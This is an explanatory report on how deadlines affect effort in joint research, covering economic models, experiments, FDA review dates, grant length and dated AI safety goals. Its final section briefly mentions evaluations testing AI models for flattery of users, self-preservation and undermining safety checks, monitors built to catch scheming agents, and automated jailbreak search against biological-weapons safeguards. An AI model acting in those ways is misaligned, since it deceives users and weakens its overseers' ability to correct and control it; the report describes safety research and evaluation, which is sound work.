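Stopping cannot rest on each laboratory expecting the other to stop, because one that continued alone would still gain 0.06.

The laboratories would do best if they believed in the deadline and then broke it. They would work at full effort for ten months and continue slowly afterwards, and each could expect 0.55 from the start, compared with 0.51 if they kept the deadline. But this works only if they don't foresee that they will break the deadline, which is unlikely once they have done it before.

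### What an expected extension does

If both laboratories are certain they will carry on after the deadline with no new date, they behave as if there were no deadline, and the gain of 0.007 disappears.

Suppose instead that they expect an extension with probability q, and that work then continues without a new date. Full effort from the start now requires

1 − c/p₀ ≥ m(n − c)(1 − E)/(r + nm) + qE(1 − c/p_T),

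where E = exp(−(r + nm)T) and p_T is the belief at the deadline. The last term is new. It is the value of carrying on with a feasible project after the deadline, multiplied by the chance of an extension and by E, which allows for discounting and for the chance that the search has already succeeded. This gives the laboratories something to wait for, so the deadline has to come sooner to keep them working.

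| Chance of an extension | Full-effort deadline | Share of the gain that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 months | 100% |
| 25% | 9.1 months | 83% |
| 50% | 7.8 months | 60% |
| 75% | 5.6 months | 30% |
| Certain | None | 0% |

With an even chance of an extension, the full-effort deadline falls from 0.83 years (ten months) to 0.65 years (about eight months). If the laboratories still set a ten-month deadline, they would work slowly for about the first two months and then switch to full effort.

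An extension does much less harm if it ends on a second date that everybody believes in. If the laboratories know that a ten-month deadline will be extended by exactly four months, they in effect have a fourteen-month deadline, which still gives each of them between 0.506 and 0.509. It is hard to make the second date more believable than the first, though it helps that the temptation to carry on shrinks quickly. If the four extra months came as a surprise and the laboratories worked at full effort throughout them, their belief would fall to 0.28, and carrying on after that would be worth only about 0.02 to each.

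### A rare temptation can do as much harm

The deadline is easier to keep when partners can hide their successes. In the example with the two markers, if successes stay hidden, neither laboratory wants more time after fifteen months, because further work is by then only just worth the effort.

The partners are tempted to carry on only if they learn at the deadline that both have failed, which happens in 8 percent of cases. They know that the test is possible, and carrying on would be worth 5 to each.

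Even so, the deadline becomes useless if the laboratories are sure they would carry on in those few cases. If only one marker is found, it would normally add 10 to what a laboratory gets. If an extension is guaranteed, that marker adds only 5, because the laboratories would otherwise continue and get 5 anyway. A second marker adds 3. Finding a marker costs 5, so no laboratory would work hard unless it were certain that its partner had nothing, and the whole gain of 1.39 is lost.

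A 50 percent chance of an extension does less harm here than in the first example. It shortens the full-effort deadline from fifteen months to just under ten, but each laboratory keeps about 85 percent of the gain.

### Who could undo the deadline, and at what price?

An arrangement can hold the first pair of laboratories to their deadline only if the penalty for continuing exceeds the 0.27 they would gain between them. The laboratories must also be unable to cancel the arrangement themselves, since both would agree to do so.

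A funder could let the money lapse after ten months, but it may want to continue too. The impatient funder from the earlier example, who discounts at 30 percent and ignores the laboratories' costs, could expect 0.16 from letting the search go on. The lapse is believable if the funder has a better use for the money or has to return it to somebody else. It also enforces the deadline only if the laboratories cannot fund the work themselves, and another month at full effort would cost each of them just 0.02.

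Moving staff to other projects makes restarting costly. The laboratories will stay stopped if restarting costs each of them more than about 0.13. But their own managers can move the staff back, and this costs least in the first few weeks, before people have settled into other work.

A deadline set by law is harder for the partners to undo because they have to persuade a legislature or a regulator. But they will all want the same postponement and can lobby for it together. Legislators may grant it, as they have for some deadlines that applied to AI developers.

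Reputation needs no setup, but it only gives people a reason to keep a deadline if they expect to set more. Suppose that breaking one deadline means nobody believes the next. If the laboratories start a similar project every year, their future deadlines are worth a total of about 0.07 to each of them, which is less than the 0.13 they gain by breaking this one. The impatient funder gains about 0.10 from each deadline that people believe. With one project a year, that adds up to about 0.30 even at a 30 percent discount rate, which outweighs the 0.16. Laboratories that can hide their successes would also have enough to lose, because each deadline is worth 1.39 to them.

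So an impatient funder with many projects can be better at enforcing the deadline than the partners are. This assumes that others will see an extension as a broken promise. But if a project has a 43 percent chance of being feasible, everyone has a respectable excuse for continuing, and the funder's reputation may survive an extension.

### A manager who keeps asking for more

The person in charge may also be the one who wants to keep the project going. *Project design with limited commitment and teams* (Georgiadis, Lippman and Tang, 2014) studies a manager who decides how large a project should be. When the project is finished, the workers share a fixed fraction of its value and the manager keeps the rest. Because the requirements of a new product are hard to describe in advance, she can commit to the final size only when the project is close to it.

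The manager wants a larger project as work progresses, because workers speed up as they approach the end and an extra feature then delays the finish by less than it would have at the start. The workers make the extra effort, while she only has to wait longer. The workers foresee the extra demands and work less hard from the beginning. Georgiadis and colleagues mention accounts of Steve Jobs repeatedly changing the requirements for the first iPod while the team was building it.

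The table applies their formulas to two workers. All figures are relative to a manager who can commit to the size at the start.

| What the manager does | Size | Time to finish | Manager's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits to the size at the start | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Cannot commit | 136 | 130 | 93 |
| Lets the workers choose the size | 77 | 82 | 96 |
| Fixes only the date | 61 | 60 | 101 |

A manager who cannot commit does better by letting the workers choose the project's size, because the size they prefer does not change as the work progresses. She does better still by fixing a date and accepting whatever they have built by then.

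The last row assumes that the manager can keep to the date. Georgiadis and colleagues consider this plausible even for a manager who cannot commit to a project size, but their formulas suggest that she would be tempted to extend the deadline too. At the best date for two workers, the product is growing at 1.67 times the discount rate. If she discounts at 10 percent a year, it gains almost 17 percent a year, so she would want a little more time.

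In theory, she would do even better by setting both a date and a required size, but she would then have to throw away a valuable product if it was still too small on that date. The paper dismisses this arrangement as unrealistic because she would always prefer to renegotiate. The workers would anticipate this and behave as if there were no deadline, or as if they could choose the size themselves.

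The rule for settling disagreements also matters. If ending the project requires everyone's consent, it continues until it reaches the manager's preferred size, but if continuing requires everyone's consent, it ends at the workers' preferred size. A deadline that only a unanimous vote can extend follows the second rule. It would not stop the two laboratories, which would both vote to continue, but it could work if the funder also had a vote and wanted the money back.

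### A fine instead of a stop

The laboratories are tempted to renegotiate the deadline because stopping the project destroys something valuable. A fine for missing the date can give them the same reason to hurry without destroying anything.

Suppose each laboratory owes an outsider 0.42 if neither has found the test after ten months, and both may then carry on. If the project is feasible, the fine equals what a laboratory can expect to gain from continuing. Both therefore work at full effort for the first ten months, as they would under a deadline they were sure to keep. Afterwards, cancelling the fine would create no joint gain for the laboratories and the outsider to share, because the outsider would lose whatever the laboratories saved.

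On its own, the fine would leave each laboratory with an expected value of 0.42, less than the 0.50 it gets with no deadline, because the laboratory must also pay the fine when the project was impossible from the start. But the outsider could pay each laboratory about 0.14 in advance and still break even. Each could then expect 0.55, the same as when they break a deadline they believed in, but without anyone having to be surprised.

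This arrangement has practical problems. The outsider profits if the search fails. Laboratories that secretly know the project is hopeless would gladly take the advance payment, and a laboratory with little money may be unable to pay the fine.

Penalties for failure are common in careers. In *Career concerns with exponential learning*, Bonatti and Hörner (2017) studied a single worker whose wage depends on how able the market thinks he is. Only an able worker can have a breakthrough, but any worker without one by the end of a probationary period incurs a fixed penalty, such as worse later prospects. They note that the penalty gives the worker some commitment and in some cases leaves him better off.

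### Why not stop at a belief instead of a date?

If a stopping rule ends the project when the evidence is poor enough, partners can put off the end by working slowly. Such a rule may still seem easier to defend than a date, because it depends on the evidence.

*Career Patterns and Career Concerns* (Bonatti and Hörner, 2011), an earlier draft marked as preliminary, compares the two for a single worker whose effort the market can see. Its stopping rule, called a finishing line, ends the worker's employment when the market's assessment of his ability falls to a certain level.

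A finishing line makes the worker try hard at the wrong times. While his reputation is good, his wage is high and he has little reason to bring the end closer, so he does nothing. As his reputation declines, his wage falls and he works hard, partly to end an unrewarding job sooner, although success is now unlikely. Bonatti and Hörner found that the best finishing line would end the job immediately, so a deadline is always better.

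Agreeing to stop at a set level of belief would also be bad for the two laboratories, but for a different reason. Suppose they can see each other's effort and agree to stop when their belief reaches 0.43, the level it would reach under the ten-month deadline. Together they can then do 1.66 units of unsuccessful work before stopping, and each would rather the other did it.

If the laboratories' plans depend only on the belief they share, each starts at 16 percent of its maximum rate, slightly below the 17 percent it would choose with no rule. They slow down as they approach the line and never reach it, whereas the worker hurries towards it. Each laboratory can expect 0.40, about as much as one working alone.

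If the laboratories cannot see each other's effort, they can only infer how much evidence they have from the time that has passed, so a stopping rule still amounts to a fixed date.

### Dates that partners enforce themselves

Partners can keep some end dates without outside enforcement. Campbell and colleagues found equilibria in which both partners launch the project at the same moment, whether or not they have succeeded. This moment works as a deadline, even if the official deadline is much later.

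Suppose the two laboratories looking for markers both expect to launch after fifteen months. Either can end the project for both, so a laboratory that expects its partner to launch at fifteen months gains nothing by refusing to launch.

Whether the laboratories keep the deadline also depends on what they would believe if it passed without a launch. The paper says only that suitable beliefs can support the date. It would be enough for each laboratory to believe that the other has a marker. A laboratory without a marker would then want to launch at once, because finding a second marker is not worth the work to the laboratory that does it. A laboratory with a marker would also launch, since it would expect no further work from its partner.

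The workers in Georgiadis and colleagues' model can do something similar to their manager. If they all stop working once the project reaches a certain size, her best choice is to finish it immediately, because she gains nothing by waiting. No worker gains by continuing alone, since that would lead to a larger project than the workers want. She can prevent this by committing to a few more features before they stop.

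These deadlines are kept because one side can end the project for everyone. In the first example, neither laboratory can stop the other from searching, so they would need someone else to enforce a deadline.

Real partners may also be able to start again after a launch, which is final in Campbell and colleagues' model. If two laboratories launched on the agreed date and discovered that neither had a marker, they could resume the search. If they expected to do so, they would have less reason to work hard before the date.

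## What does the evidence on deadlines show?

The models predict that partners in a joint search hold back when they have plenty of time, and that a nearer end date makes them work harder from the first day. No published experiment appears to have tested this by giving some teams a short deadline and others a long one, keeping everything else the same, and comparing how hard they work.

The existing studies test related predictions. Laboratory experiments with partners can show whether people free-ride at all, and at least one can show whether effort rises as a known end approaches. Experiments that vary the deadline have mostly used students working alone, so they test whether a deadline helps people stick to their own plans. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has target dates for reviewing new medicines, so researchers can study whether haste lowers the quality of a decision. Comparisons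 of research grants provide evidence on whether people with more time choose different projects. None of these studies tests whether partners keep quiet about a success until the deadline.

### Free-riding on information

In *Bandits in the lab*, Hoelzemann and Klein (2021) tested the model of Keller and colleagues, in which partners share information but keep their own winnings. They recruited 100 people at a university in Sydney and put them in groups of two or three. At every moment, each player chose between a safe option, which paid 10 points a second, and a risky one, which had an even chance of being worthless. Otherwise, the risky option paid 2,500 points at random moments, once every 100 seconds on average, so it was worth 25 points a second. Players could see one another's choices and winnings.

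In half of the groups, the risky option was either good for everyone or worthless for everyone, so each player could learn from the others' failures. In the other half, the computer drew the quality of each player's option separately, so players could learn nothing from watching the others. Comparing the two halves shows what people do when someone else's search can replace their own.

| | Pairs, shared quality | Pairs, separate quality | Threes, shared quality | Threes, separate quality |
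|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of players taking the risky option | 59% | 82% | 54% | 84% |
| The same, at beliefs where free-riding pays | 51% | 78% | 51% | 78% |
| Share of time with exactly one player taking it, before any success | 63% | 20% | 50% | 8% |
| Average winnings in points | 1,236 | 1,031 | 1,420 | 981 |

The top row overstates free-riding because players who share information see more failures and should become pessimistic sooner. The row below corrects for this by comparing players with the same evidence, at beliefs between 23 percent and about 35 percent. In that range, a lone player should still take the risk, but a player with a partner may prefer to watch. Risk-taking there was about 27 percentage points lower when players could learn from each other.

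Some of this gap may not be strategic free-riding. Players who shared information also took less risk at higher beliefs, where in theory they had no reason to hold back (in pairs, 68 percent compared with 90 percent for those who didn't share). Hoelzemann and Klein therefore measured how much risk-taking fell from the higher to the lower range of beliefs. It fell further in pairs that shared information, as strategic free-riding would predict, but they found no clear difference in groups of three.

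Pairs who could learn from each other still earned about 20% more than players who could not, and groups of three earned almost 50% more, though the evidence for the gain in pairs is weaker.

Pairs with shared information spent nearly two-thirds of the time with one player searching and the other watching, and the players often swapped roles (see the row on single risk-takers). Models of deadlines mostly assume the symmetric equilibrium, but these players took turns without talking. If real partners do the same, they lose less by having no deadline than the symmetric calculation suggests. However, the experiment allowed only all-or-nothing choices, so players could not settle into the steady low effort of the symmetric equilibrium. They could also see what their partners were doing, which the two laboratories cannot.

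Each game ended at a random moment, after two minutes on average. A player who had already played for three minutes could still expect two more, so the expected time left never shrank. This kind of ending works like a discount rate because it makes early gains more valuable than later ones. The game had no fixed end, so its results can't show what a deadline does.

*Strategic Experimentation in the Lab* (Boyce, Bruner and McKee, 2016) reports an earlier experiment with only two players and two periods. One player had less to lose by taking the risk, so it was clear who ought to go first. Players took the risk too rarely in general, but they also held back strategically when they could learn from the other player's choice.

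Deck and Kimbrough (2017), in *Experimenting with Contests for Experimentation*, studied contests in which success might be impossible and contestants might learn from one another. They varied how the prize was divided. Because the contestants were rivals, we can infer little from the results about partners who all benefit from any success.

### A joint project with a known last stage

The two laboratories share both the prize and the information. Brütt (2025), in *How teams overcome free-riding in strategic experimentation*, tested a small version of Bonatti and Hörner's model in which partners also share both. The 384 participants were students recruited through a laboratory in Amsterdam. Each played 30 rounds online in 2020, with a new partner in each round.

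Each round had two stages, and everybody knew it would end after the second. The project had a 50 percent chance of being feasible. In each stage, the two student partners each chose how much to invest, from 0 to 100 percent. Investing a fraction e cost a partner 2e² euros, so investing 100 percent cost €2 and investing 50 percent cost €0.50. If the project was feasible, the chance of a breakthrough in a stage was the average of the two investments. A breakthrough paid each partner €13.

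As in the theory of the two laboratories, partners who care only about their own earnings should invest little at first and much more in the last stage, when they have nothing left to wait for. The pair would do best to invest everything immediately, since this settles whether the project is feasible.

| | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted, investment hidden from the partner | 34% | 65% |
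| Observed, hidden | 61% | 34% |
| Predicted, investment visible to the partner | 10% | 77% |
| Observed, visible | 71% | 27% |
| Best plan for the pair | 100% | 0% |

Brütt found that the students did roughly the opposite of what the theory predicts. They put in most of their money at the start and slowed down before the known end, when the model predicts a rush. Practice did not change this, since the results were much the same in the last 15 rounds.

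Based on the averages alone, a feasible project would have a 74 percent chance of success when investment was hidden, compared with 77 percent in theory for selfish partners. The students succeeded about as often as the theory predicts, but they did so sooner.

The students invested about 15 percent more in the first stage when their partner could see it. This also contradicted the prediction that they would hold back to avoid discouraging their partner. The difference fell just short of statistical significance at the usual 5 percent level over all 30 rounds (p = 0.058) and just reached it in the second half (p = 0.046).

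Brütt asked the students about their beliefs to find out whether they had overlooked the danger of discouraging their partner. Those who could see their partner's investment understood this danger fairly well. For every ten percentage points that a partner had visibly invested without success, a student's belief in the project was 1.6 points lower. For every ten points of lost belief, the student invested 6.6 points less in the second stage. Students also expected their partners to react in this way.

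But the effect is weak. Together, these figures imply that ten extra points of visible investment reduced the partner's later investment by only about one point. If partners had followed Bayes' rule exactly and replied selfishly, the reduction would have been about five points at the average investment observed. Errors in the reported beliefs may make the measured effect look smaller than it was. Students who wanted to show they were willing to work therefore risked little by doing so. Brütt's explanation is that visible work on a shared project lets people lead by example and sets a norm of high investment.

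The theory's predictions were more accurate when the partners worked on separate projects and a success in either paid both. Predicted first-stage investments were 47 percent when hidden and 50 percent when visible, and students actually invested 50 and 57 percent. Most of the unexpected effort therefore came from working on the same project.

In the experiment, people free-rode when they shared only information but largely stopped when they shared the prize too, although the theory gives them more reason to free-ride in the second case. Perhaps a shared prize makes strangers feel like a team. That might also happen between laboratories, but a student risked only two euros of the experimenter's money, while a laboratory director has to explain a year of spending on a test that somebody else found. The experiment weakens the claim that partners always hold back, but it doesn't show that they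 won't hold back when the work is long and expensive.

### How the missing experiment might look

A small change to Brütt's game would test a deadline directly. Some teams would play only the first stage, and the project would then end.

A selfish student with no second stage to wait for should invest 81 percent instead of 34. If the project is feasible, its chance of success would be 81 percent after one stage, compared with 77 percent after two. But each partner's expected earnings would fall from €4.06 to €3.96, because investing so much at once is expensive. These figures follow from the game's payoffs. As in the theory of the two laboratories, an outsider who wants a quick result would gain much more than the partners.

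The students already invested 61 percent with a second stage ahead of them. A deadline could still raise this, but there would be less free-riding to remove than the theory assumes, so the improvement might be modest. Comparing one-stage and two-stage teams would show how much a deadline helps, at least in this game.

### Deadlines for people working alone

Much more research concerns people who want deadlines to stop themselves from procrastinating. The best-known experiment, reported in *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance* (Ariely and Wertenbroch, 2002), gave participants three weeks to proofread three tedious texts. They earned 10 cents for each error they found and lost a dollar for each day they were late. Some had one deadline at the end, some had evenly spaced deadlines imposed on them, and some could set their own. Many in the last group set themselves deadlines, and this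 helped, but people with imposed, evenly spaced deadlines found the most errors, were the least late and earned the most.

In *Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, And Performance"*, Hyndman and Bisin (2025) repeated the experiment with 124 people, after registering their hypotheses and methods. They found no sign that the type of deadline affected errors found, days late or earnings. A near-identical run with 120 people the year before had given the same result. Participants did want deadlines, as in the original, and about nine in ten of those allowed to set them chose to.

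Hyndman and Bisin had to reconstruct the procedure for their replication because the original authors no longer had the instructions. They also moved the work online, doubled the payments and made sure that nobody could lose money. Given the average results that Ariely and Wertenbroch reported, many of the original participants should have owed money under the original payment rule, but the reported payments do not reflect this.

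Everyone in the original experiment apparently completed all three tasks, but only about two in five people did in the replication. Dropping out is common when people work in their own time, and the replication's result was the same whether or not the analysis included those who dropped out. The replication's sample was large enough to have a good chance of detecting effects of the original size, though it could have missed a much smaller one.

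Other experiments cast doubt on the original finding. Burger, Charness and Lynham (2011) offered students $95 for spending 75 hours studying in a set place over five weeks. Over 60 percent completed the hours when they had only the final deadline. When they also had to do about 12 hours in each of the first four weeks, about 40 percent finished.

*Present-Bias, Procrastination and Deadlines in a Field Experiment* (Bisin and Hyndman, 2019) reports an experiment in which 278 students were paid to put 150 or 200 words in alphabetical order without a mistake. Of these students, 81 had one week to do this once for $20, and 197 had two weeks to do it three times for $15 each. Students who missed a deadline lost the payment for that task. Those with earlier deadlines, whether imposed or self-chosen, did not complete the tasks more often or sooner.

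Many students began close to the deadline, made a mistake they couldn't find and ran out of time. Those who gave up on one task rarely tried the next. Students who described themselves as less conscientious were more likely to set deadlines, but with three tasks to do, they controlled themselves quite well without deadlines. Bisin and Hyndman conclude that students underestimated their own self-control and overestimated their ability to finish, so they set deadlines that could hurt them.

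These results do not test the models of joint research. A student alphabetising words has no partner who might do the work for her, so a deadline cannot reduce free-riding. Even if the original finding had held up, it would have supported using deadlines to overcome weak will, but it would not have shown whether they make the two laboratories work harder.

The models assume that partners know how likely an hour of work is to succeed, but people in the field experiment were too confident about this. The same may be true of teams. Two laboratories that overestimate their chances would also leave too small a margin before the deadline, so a firm date would hurt them more than the models predict.

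### A regulator that has to decide by a date

The FDA had no fixed time for reviewing a new drug until Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act in 1992. Under the act, drug companies pay fees that fund extra reviewers, and in return the agency aims to decide by a set date. It has six months for drugs that promise an important advance and, since 1997, ten months for most others. According to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, the agency promised to meet these dates for 90 percent of new drugs. It isn't legally required to meet them, but its future funding may suffer if it often misses them.

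Earlier sections called this kind of date a target, though this one has a penalty attached. The review can continue after the date passes. Only one agency is involved, so nobody else can do the work for it. The dates can show whether people rush decisions as time runs out, and what happens to the quality of those decisions.

The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, KFF Health News reports. The average can be longer than the target because the agency may meet its date by asking for more data, which starts another round of review. But the fees also paid for more staff over the same years, so the drop doesn't show how much the deadlines alone sped up reviews.

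The timing of decisions provides clearer evidence. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) reasoned that if deadlines mattered, decisions should cluster just before them. There should be more decisions then than shortly before or after, and more than at the same age of an application in earlier years without deadlines. The second comparison matters because reviews might naturally take about that long. They found that decisions did cluster before the deadlines.

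They also found that drugs approved just before the date had more safety problems later. The FDA or the manufacturer withdrew them more often, and they more often received severe warnings or safety alerts. An earlier paper, *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008), estimated that the odds of a safety withdrawal were 5.5 times as high for drugs approved in the last two months before the date as for other drugs. This estimate is very imprecise because few drugs are ever withdrawn, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.3 to 27.8.

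Even a sensible, careful agency could produce this pattern. Suppose its reviewers normally approve a drug once they are 95 percent sure that it is safe enough, but accept 90 percent on the last day to avoid a penalty. Some drugs approved on the last day would then have up to a 10 percent risk of not being safe enough, compared with at most 5 percent for drugs approved earlier. Carpenter and colleagues suspected that deadlines most harm the last steps of a review, when the agency settles the wording of the label and how to manage known risks. Data on meetings with outside advisers suggested to them that deadlines cut this work short.

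However, difficult drugs may take longer to review. A drug with a worrying side effect raises more questions, so it is more likely to still be under review at the deadline. Drugs approved at the last moment would then have more problems later even if reviewers never lowered their standards. The researchers tried to correct for this by matching similar drugs, but matching can only account for differences recorded in the data.

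The FDA disputed the 2008 results as soon as they appeared. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reported that the agency could not reproduce the numbers and that its own data differed substantially. Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director at the FDA, pointed out that the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. This is a serious problem for the comparison, because few drugs are approved at other times, and those may be unusual.

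In a later reply, *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli went further. They criticised the 2012 analysis for clear errors in its data and for leaving out obvious differences between drugs. After they corrected the data and allowed for such differences, the link was "neither robust nor statistically significant". Nardinelli had already published a response to the 2008 paper, so the same people were on both sides of the dispute for years.

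The link between haste and safety problems depends on which drugs and which differences the analysis includes, so it is too fragile to treat as established. But a result that is not statistically significant does not show that haste is harmless, especially when the outcome is as rare as a withdrawal. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that even a real loss of safety might be worth accepting if patients gain enough by getting useful drugs sooner.

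Carpenter and his co-authors argued, in a passage quoted by Psychiatric Times, that relying more on staff and less on deadlines would keep reviews just as efficient without the added risk. But for the two laboratories, extra staff would speed up the search only if a deadline made the partners use them.

### Do longer grants change what people work on?

In the models, the partners already have a project and choose only how hard to work on it. A deadline known in advance may also affect which project they choose.

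Suppose a scientist working alone can pick a modest project worth 1, which takes a year on average, or an ambitious one worth 3, which takes four years on average. Successes arrive at random, as in the earlier examples. She ignores costs and discounting, and she works equally hard however long her grant lasts. With a five-year grant, she can expect 0.99 from the modest project and 2.14 from the ambitious one. With a six-month grant, she can expect 0.39 and 0.35, respectively. She picks the modest project if the grant is shorter than about ten months.

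*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) looked for such an effect among leading biomedical scientists in the United States. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private funder, supports people for five years at a time, lets them change direction and tolerates early failure. Grants from the National Institutes of Health, the main public funder, have shorter review cycles and tie the money more closely to a planned project. The paper compared scientists appointed by the institute with others who had won prestigious early-career prizes but depended on standard grants.

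By the paper's preferred estimates, an appointment increased a scientist's number of publications by 39 percent, and the number among the most-cited 1 percent by 96 percent. Appointed scientists also published 35 percent more papers that were cited less than their least successful earlier work. This is what one would expect if they had begun to take bigger risks. If the institute had merely picked scientists who were about to do well, there would be no obvious reason for the extra failures.

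The comparison cannot isolate the effect of time. Scientists at the institute had longer horizons, but they also had generous funding, more freedom and a prestigious title, and the institute chose them for their promise. The prize winners had similar records but may have differed in whatever the selectors had noticed. The end of a five-year appointment also differs from the end of the two laboratories' search, because the appointment can be renewed and the work can continue with other funding.

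In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) asked academic researchers about hypothetical grants whose size and length varied at random, so that the effects of money and time could be separated. Longer grants made tenured professors more willing to take risks, but not untenured ones. A longer grant may not remove the deadline that matters to someone whose job is at stake. Longer and larger grants also made researchers less concerned with speed. These effects were small, and the researchers would give up very little money for more time.

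The survey suggests that grant length alone explains only part of the large effects at the institute, and that freedom, money or the choice of people may explain much of the rest. However, the survey asked about an imaginary grant, and people may act differently with a real one.

### Speed, quality and the choice of project

The evidence is strongest that deadlines affect timing. Even the FDA's defenders accept that most approvals come at or just before the deadline, and the different pattern in years without deadlines suggests that the deadlines cause this. For partners in a joint search, however, the expected gain in speed still rests on theory, and in the only close test, people started early when they should have waited. Deadlines may help most when partners have separate budgets and little sense of being a team, though no experiment has compared such partners with close colleagues.

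There is no good evidence that deadlines improve the quality of work. The main experimental support came from proofreaders working alone, and the result did not replicate. The evidence that deadlines make regulators' decisions worse is disputed, and the agency with the best data had an interest in the answer. Campbell and colleagues claim that a tight deadline can raise the quality of a team's result because partners hide their successes, but no one has tested this.

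The evidence suggests that people choose more ambitious projects when they have more time and can risk failure. This evidence comes from individual scientists and from funding packages that changed several things at once. A funder who shortens a joint project to make partners work harder should therefore expect some of them to propose an easier project, but nobody has measured how many would.

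## Which dates have been set for AI developers' safety work, and what happened?

AI developers and several governments have publicly set dates for safety work, meaning work to keep advanced AI systems from causing harm. They have since kept, moved or dropped those dates.

On most of these dates, a document is due or a legal duty begins. A few are dates for a research result, but each of those applies to a single company, not to partners in a joint search. Unlike the laboratories' deadline, all of these dates are targets, and the research could continue after they passed.

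### What the developers do together

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. Its members work together on the biological, cyber and nuclear risks of AI, on security and on companies' safety frameworks, and they share information about threats.

In October 2023 the founders and several philanthropic donors also set up a fund for independent researchers. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, it has more than $10 million and has made two rounds of grants. The fund called for proposals for the second round in late 2024, and the Forum announced the winners in December 2025. This round gave more than $5 million to 11 projects, chosen from over 100 proposals. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists, among others, a project to build monitors that catch AI agents scheming and a study of how sanctions work in groups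 of AI agents. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks.

One finished project is a test of whether AI models could help someone do dangerous work with viruses. The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* describes it as complete by mid-2025. Such a test takes effort to build, but there was never much doubt that it could be built, unlike the laboratories' blood test.

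The same is true of a rating scale for jailbreaks (techniques for getting round a model's safeguards), which security experts from the Frontier Model Forum's member companies wrote together. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* describes the scale, which assessors use to score how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, how widely it works, and how easy it is to use and to discover. The Forum is still checking whether different assessors reach similar ratings, and it will take public comments until 21 December 2026.

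In early summer 2025, two of the members, Anthropic and OpenAI, also ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models. Exercises like this one are closer to mutual inspection than to a joint search. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half, which tested the models for flattery of users, attempts at self-preservation, willingness to help with misuse and the ability to undermine safety checks. OpenAI (2025) published its half on the same day, 27 August. By then it had launched GPT-5, so some of the findings concerned models that it was replacing.

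The largest of these programmes is the Alignment Project, led by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. It funds research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to act as people intend. In *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025), the institute announced a fund of over £15 million. The first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, or roughly £450,000 each. Governments, charities and companies provide the money. Cummings (2026), in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects*, reports that OpenAI promised $7.5 million and that Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also contributed.

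The projects do not share an end date. Under the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, each project receives a tailored package, with funding that depends partly on how long the project lasts. In this programme and in the Forum's fund, developers mostly pool money while outsiders do the research.

### A four-year date for a breakthrough

The date that comes closest to a deadline for a breakthrough is one OpenAI set for itself. In July 2023 it announced a new team that would try, within four years, to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and Jan Leike would lead the team, and the company promised it a fifth of the computing power secured by then. OpenAI admitted that success was not guaranteed and named no consequence for failure.

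The team lasted less than eleven months. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left, and OpenAI broke up the team and moved its work to other groups, more than three years before the four-year deadline of July 2027. Leike wrote publicly that safety had come second to products and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power.

In this case, announcing a date did not protect the team that had to meet it. The case can't show whether a distant date makes researchers work harder, because the work lost its leaders and team long before the date was near.

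### Anthropic's dated goals

In February 2026, Anthropic began publishing a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals, most of them with target dates. It hopes the list will act as a "forcing function", because many of the goals need several departments to coordinate. If Anthropic misses or changes a goal, the only formal consequence is that it reports this on the roadmap's web page. Anthropic may revise any goal, though it says it will try not to lower one simply because it failed to carry it out.

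The blogger thezvi objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that these are public goals and not commitments, and Anthropic's own wording supports that description. But Anthropic keeps a public record of every change, which most developers don't do for their promises. Its *Previous goals* keeps the original wording, so anyone can compare the goals with what the company later reported.

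| Goal | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Choose and start one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Two projects under way by 2 April |
| List what an extremely secure research environment would need, with costs and timelines | 15 May 2026, later 30 September | "Broadly achieved", by Anthropic's account |
| Build a prototype that can show which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Done |
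| Automate the search for jailbreaks and match human jailbreakers | 1 January 2027 | Done on 6 October 2026 |
| Check training and behaviour systematically against the published principles for its Claude models | 1 October 2026 | Partly done, then retired on 19 October |
| Write an internal report on keeping customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Done on 29 March |
| Publish proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Complete by 8 July, by Anthropic's account |

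The last two rows concern documents, and the others concern research or engineering. The goal about jailbreaks had the most uncertain outcome. Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" of success when it set the goal, and warned that progress on a research problem is hard to predict.

To test the new system, Anthropic compared it with people who had earned rewards for breaking the safeguards against biological weapons. The test used eight questions and three generations of safeguards, for a total of 24 comparisons. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of them and tied in the other. It took one or two days, while people had taken weeks or months. Anthropic ran and judged the comparison itself, and in October it promised a fuller account.

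The system was ready almost three months early. The record doesn't show whether the date got people working from the start or was too easy to meet to make a difference.

Anthropic postponed its plan for a secure research environment by four and a half months, ten days before the plan was due, and put the staff and money into more ordinary security improvements. By then it also doubted that isolated networks, a central part of the idea, would be practical in the next year or two. It eventually built prototypes to measure how much such an environment would slow down its researchers, but did little on physical security.

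Anthropic had learned something about the project's prospects and thought other work would do more for safety, so this postponement is not a clear case of delay through weak commitment. But partners who expect such a postponement have less incentive to hurry, even when there is a good reason for it.

The alignment goal fared worst. As part of it, Anthropic originally promised to update the public version of Claude's principles, which it calls a constitution, within 90 days of any relevant internal change. In July it decided to start the 90 days when it deploys a model trained on the new version, which allows more time if training or testing takes long.

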